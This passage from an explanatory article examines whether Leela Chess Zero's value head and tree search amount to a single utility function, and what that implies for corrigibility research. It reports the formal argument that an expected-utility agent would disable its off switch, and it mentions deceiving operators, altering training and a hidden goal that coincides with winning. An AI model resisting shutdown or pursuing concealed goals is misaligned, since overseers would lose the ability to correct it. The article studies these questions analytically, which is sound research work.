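| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
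| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search can correct the policy head because of how it decides which move to explore next. It picks the move with the highest

*Q* + *cP*√(total visits) / (1 + *N*)

where *Q* is the average value found after the move, *P* is the policy head's probability, *N* is the number of visits so far, and *c* controls exploration. A low *P* delays the first visits to a sacrifice. Once the search has made the move, the value head usually recognises the new position as good, *Q* rises, and the low *P* matters less and less.

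The engine can behave much more like a system with one objective than either head does alone, but it still depends on the value head. The training search got 0.6 percent of the overridden puzzles wrong. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the winning move as lost, and the search gave that move few visits.

### Can we treat the value head as a utility function?

The question matters for AI alignment research on corrigibility, meaning an agent's acceptance of correction or shutdown. Formal work on this topic often models an agent that maximises the expected value of a fixed utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome.

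This assumption creates a problem. For example, an agent might expect a utility of 0.8 if it continues and 0 if someone switches it off. To maximise utility, it would disable the off switch if it could do so without losing any utility. If being switched off had a utility of 1 instead, the agent would try to get itself switched off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues analysed several ways of balancing these incentives in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found none that met all their requirements.

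AlphaZero looks like a natural example of an agent that follows one objective. Its utility function is the reward at the end of the game, and its value head estimates expected utility. The tree search looks for moves that make this estimate high. We could change the engine's goal without retraining it. If we reversed the sign of every value estimate and every exact game result, a long enough search would look for ways to lose.

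The first argument against a single objective is that the value head's target shifts as the players improve, while the utility of winning stays the same. The value head also only approximates that target, as the overridden puzzles show, and the policy head can depart from the value head's output. In 97.0 percent of those puzzles, comparing the value head's outputs one move ahead would have favoured the winning move over the one the policy head chose.

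Utility theory allows an agent to have inaccurate expectations, so errors in the value head don't refute the claim that the engine maximises expected results. The policy head's departures are a more serious objection, because a network that plays without search never makes the comparison the formal argument relies on.

Jenner doubts that Leela's network explicitly represents its objective. An internal search could use many chess-specific heuristics without representing the goal of winning anywhere. The network would then have no "goal slot", a part that someone could change to give the same search a new aim. Jenner and colleagues did not look for a goal slot, so this is an untested expectation. It applies only to the network, because the external tree search does have such a slot.

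Shard theory goes further in rejecting a single utility function. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Pope and Turner propose that human values consist of many influences on decisions, which past rewards built up and particular contexts activate. Proponents expect something similar in AI systems that learn from rewards. Leela's policy head is a partial parallel, because a tendency towards safe play competes with look-ahead and the outcome depends on the position.

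But the parallel doesn't show that Leela values safety. Its tendency could be a prediction about good moves that is right on average. If so, further training on overridden puzzles should weaken the tendency in those positions, since the training target favours the solution. A tendency could resist such training if it influenced its own training data by keeping the search from exploring the winning move. Leela's visit counts show that this rarely happens.

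Online discussion of the AlphaZero paper by McGrath and colleagues mostly concerned whether different learners arrive at the same natural concepts. Some readers took the familiar piece values as evidence that they do. Even if those readers are right, shared concepts can't establish a system's objective, because two players can share a concept of king safety while one tries to win and the other tries to lose.

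### What chess can and can't tell us about other systems

Chess suits these experiments because researchers know the reward exactly and can check the best move with a strong engine. Jenner points out that other systems may offer neither advantage. A model of the real world is also much messier than a chessboard, and look-ahead may be less useful in other tasks. Jenner reports that even in chess, the look-ahead mechanisms are much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles.

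The rules of chess also leave out the actions that make corrigibility difficult, such as disabling an off switch, deceiving an operator or changing the next round of training. AlphaZero's choices in a game therefore can't show whether it would accept shutdown. They can only help test an assumption behind the formal results, that training on a fixed reward produces a system that maximises a fixed utility function. Leela is evidence that this can be approximately true of an engine with search and much less true of the network inside it.

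Search may play a similar role in other systems. Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela's training with that of language models that learn to reason by sampling chains of thought and receiving a reward for correct answers. Leela's search revisits an unlikely move once its value looks good, but a language model that almost never samples the right chain gets almost no reward from which to learn it, so a misplaced tendency could be harder to correct in the language model. This is a hypothesis based on how the two kinds of training work, not a result of the chess experiments.

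One commenter on Jenner's post suggested that look-ahead could be useful for safety even if a system has no explicit objective, because researchers might detect a harmful plan by reading the system's planned actions in advance. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives may matter less than the post implied, but thought researchers don't yet understand Leela well enough to do this. Jenner wrote that if Leela's network were pursuing another goal that usually coincides with winning, the look-ahead experiments would not have revealed it.
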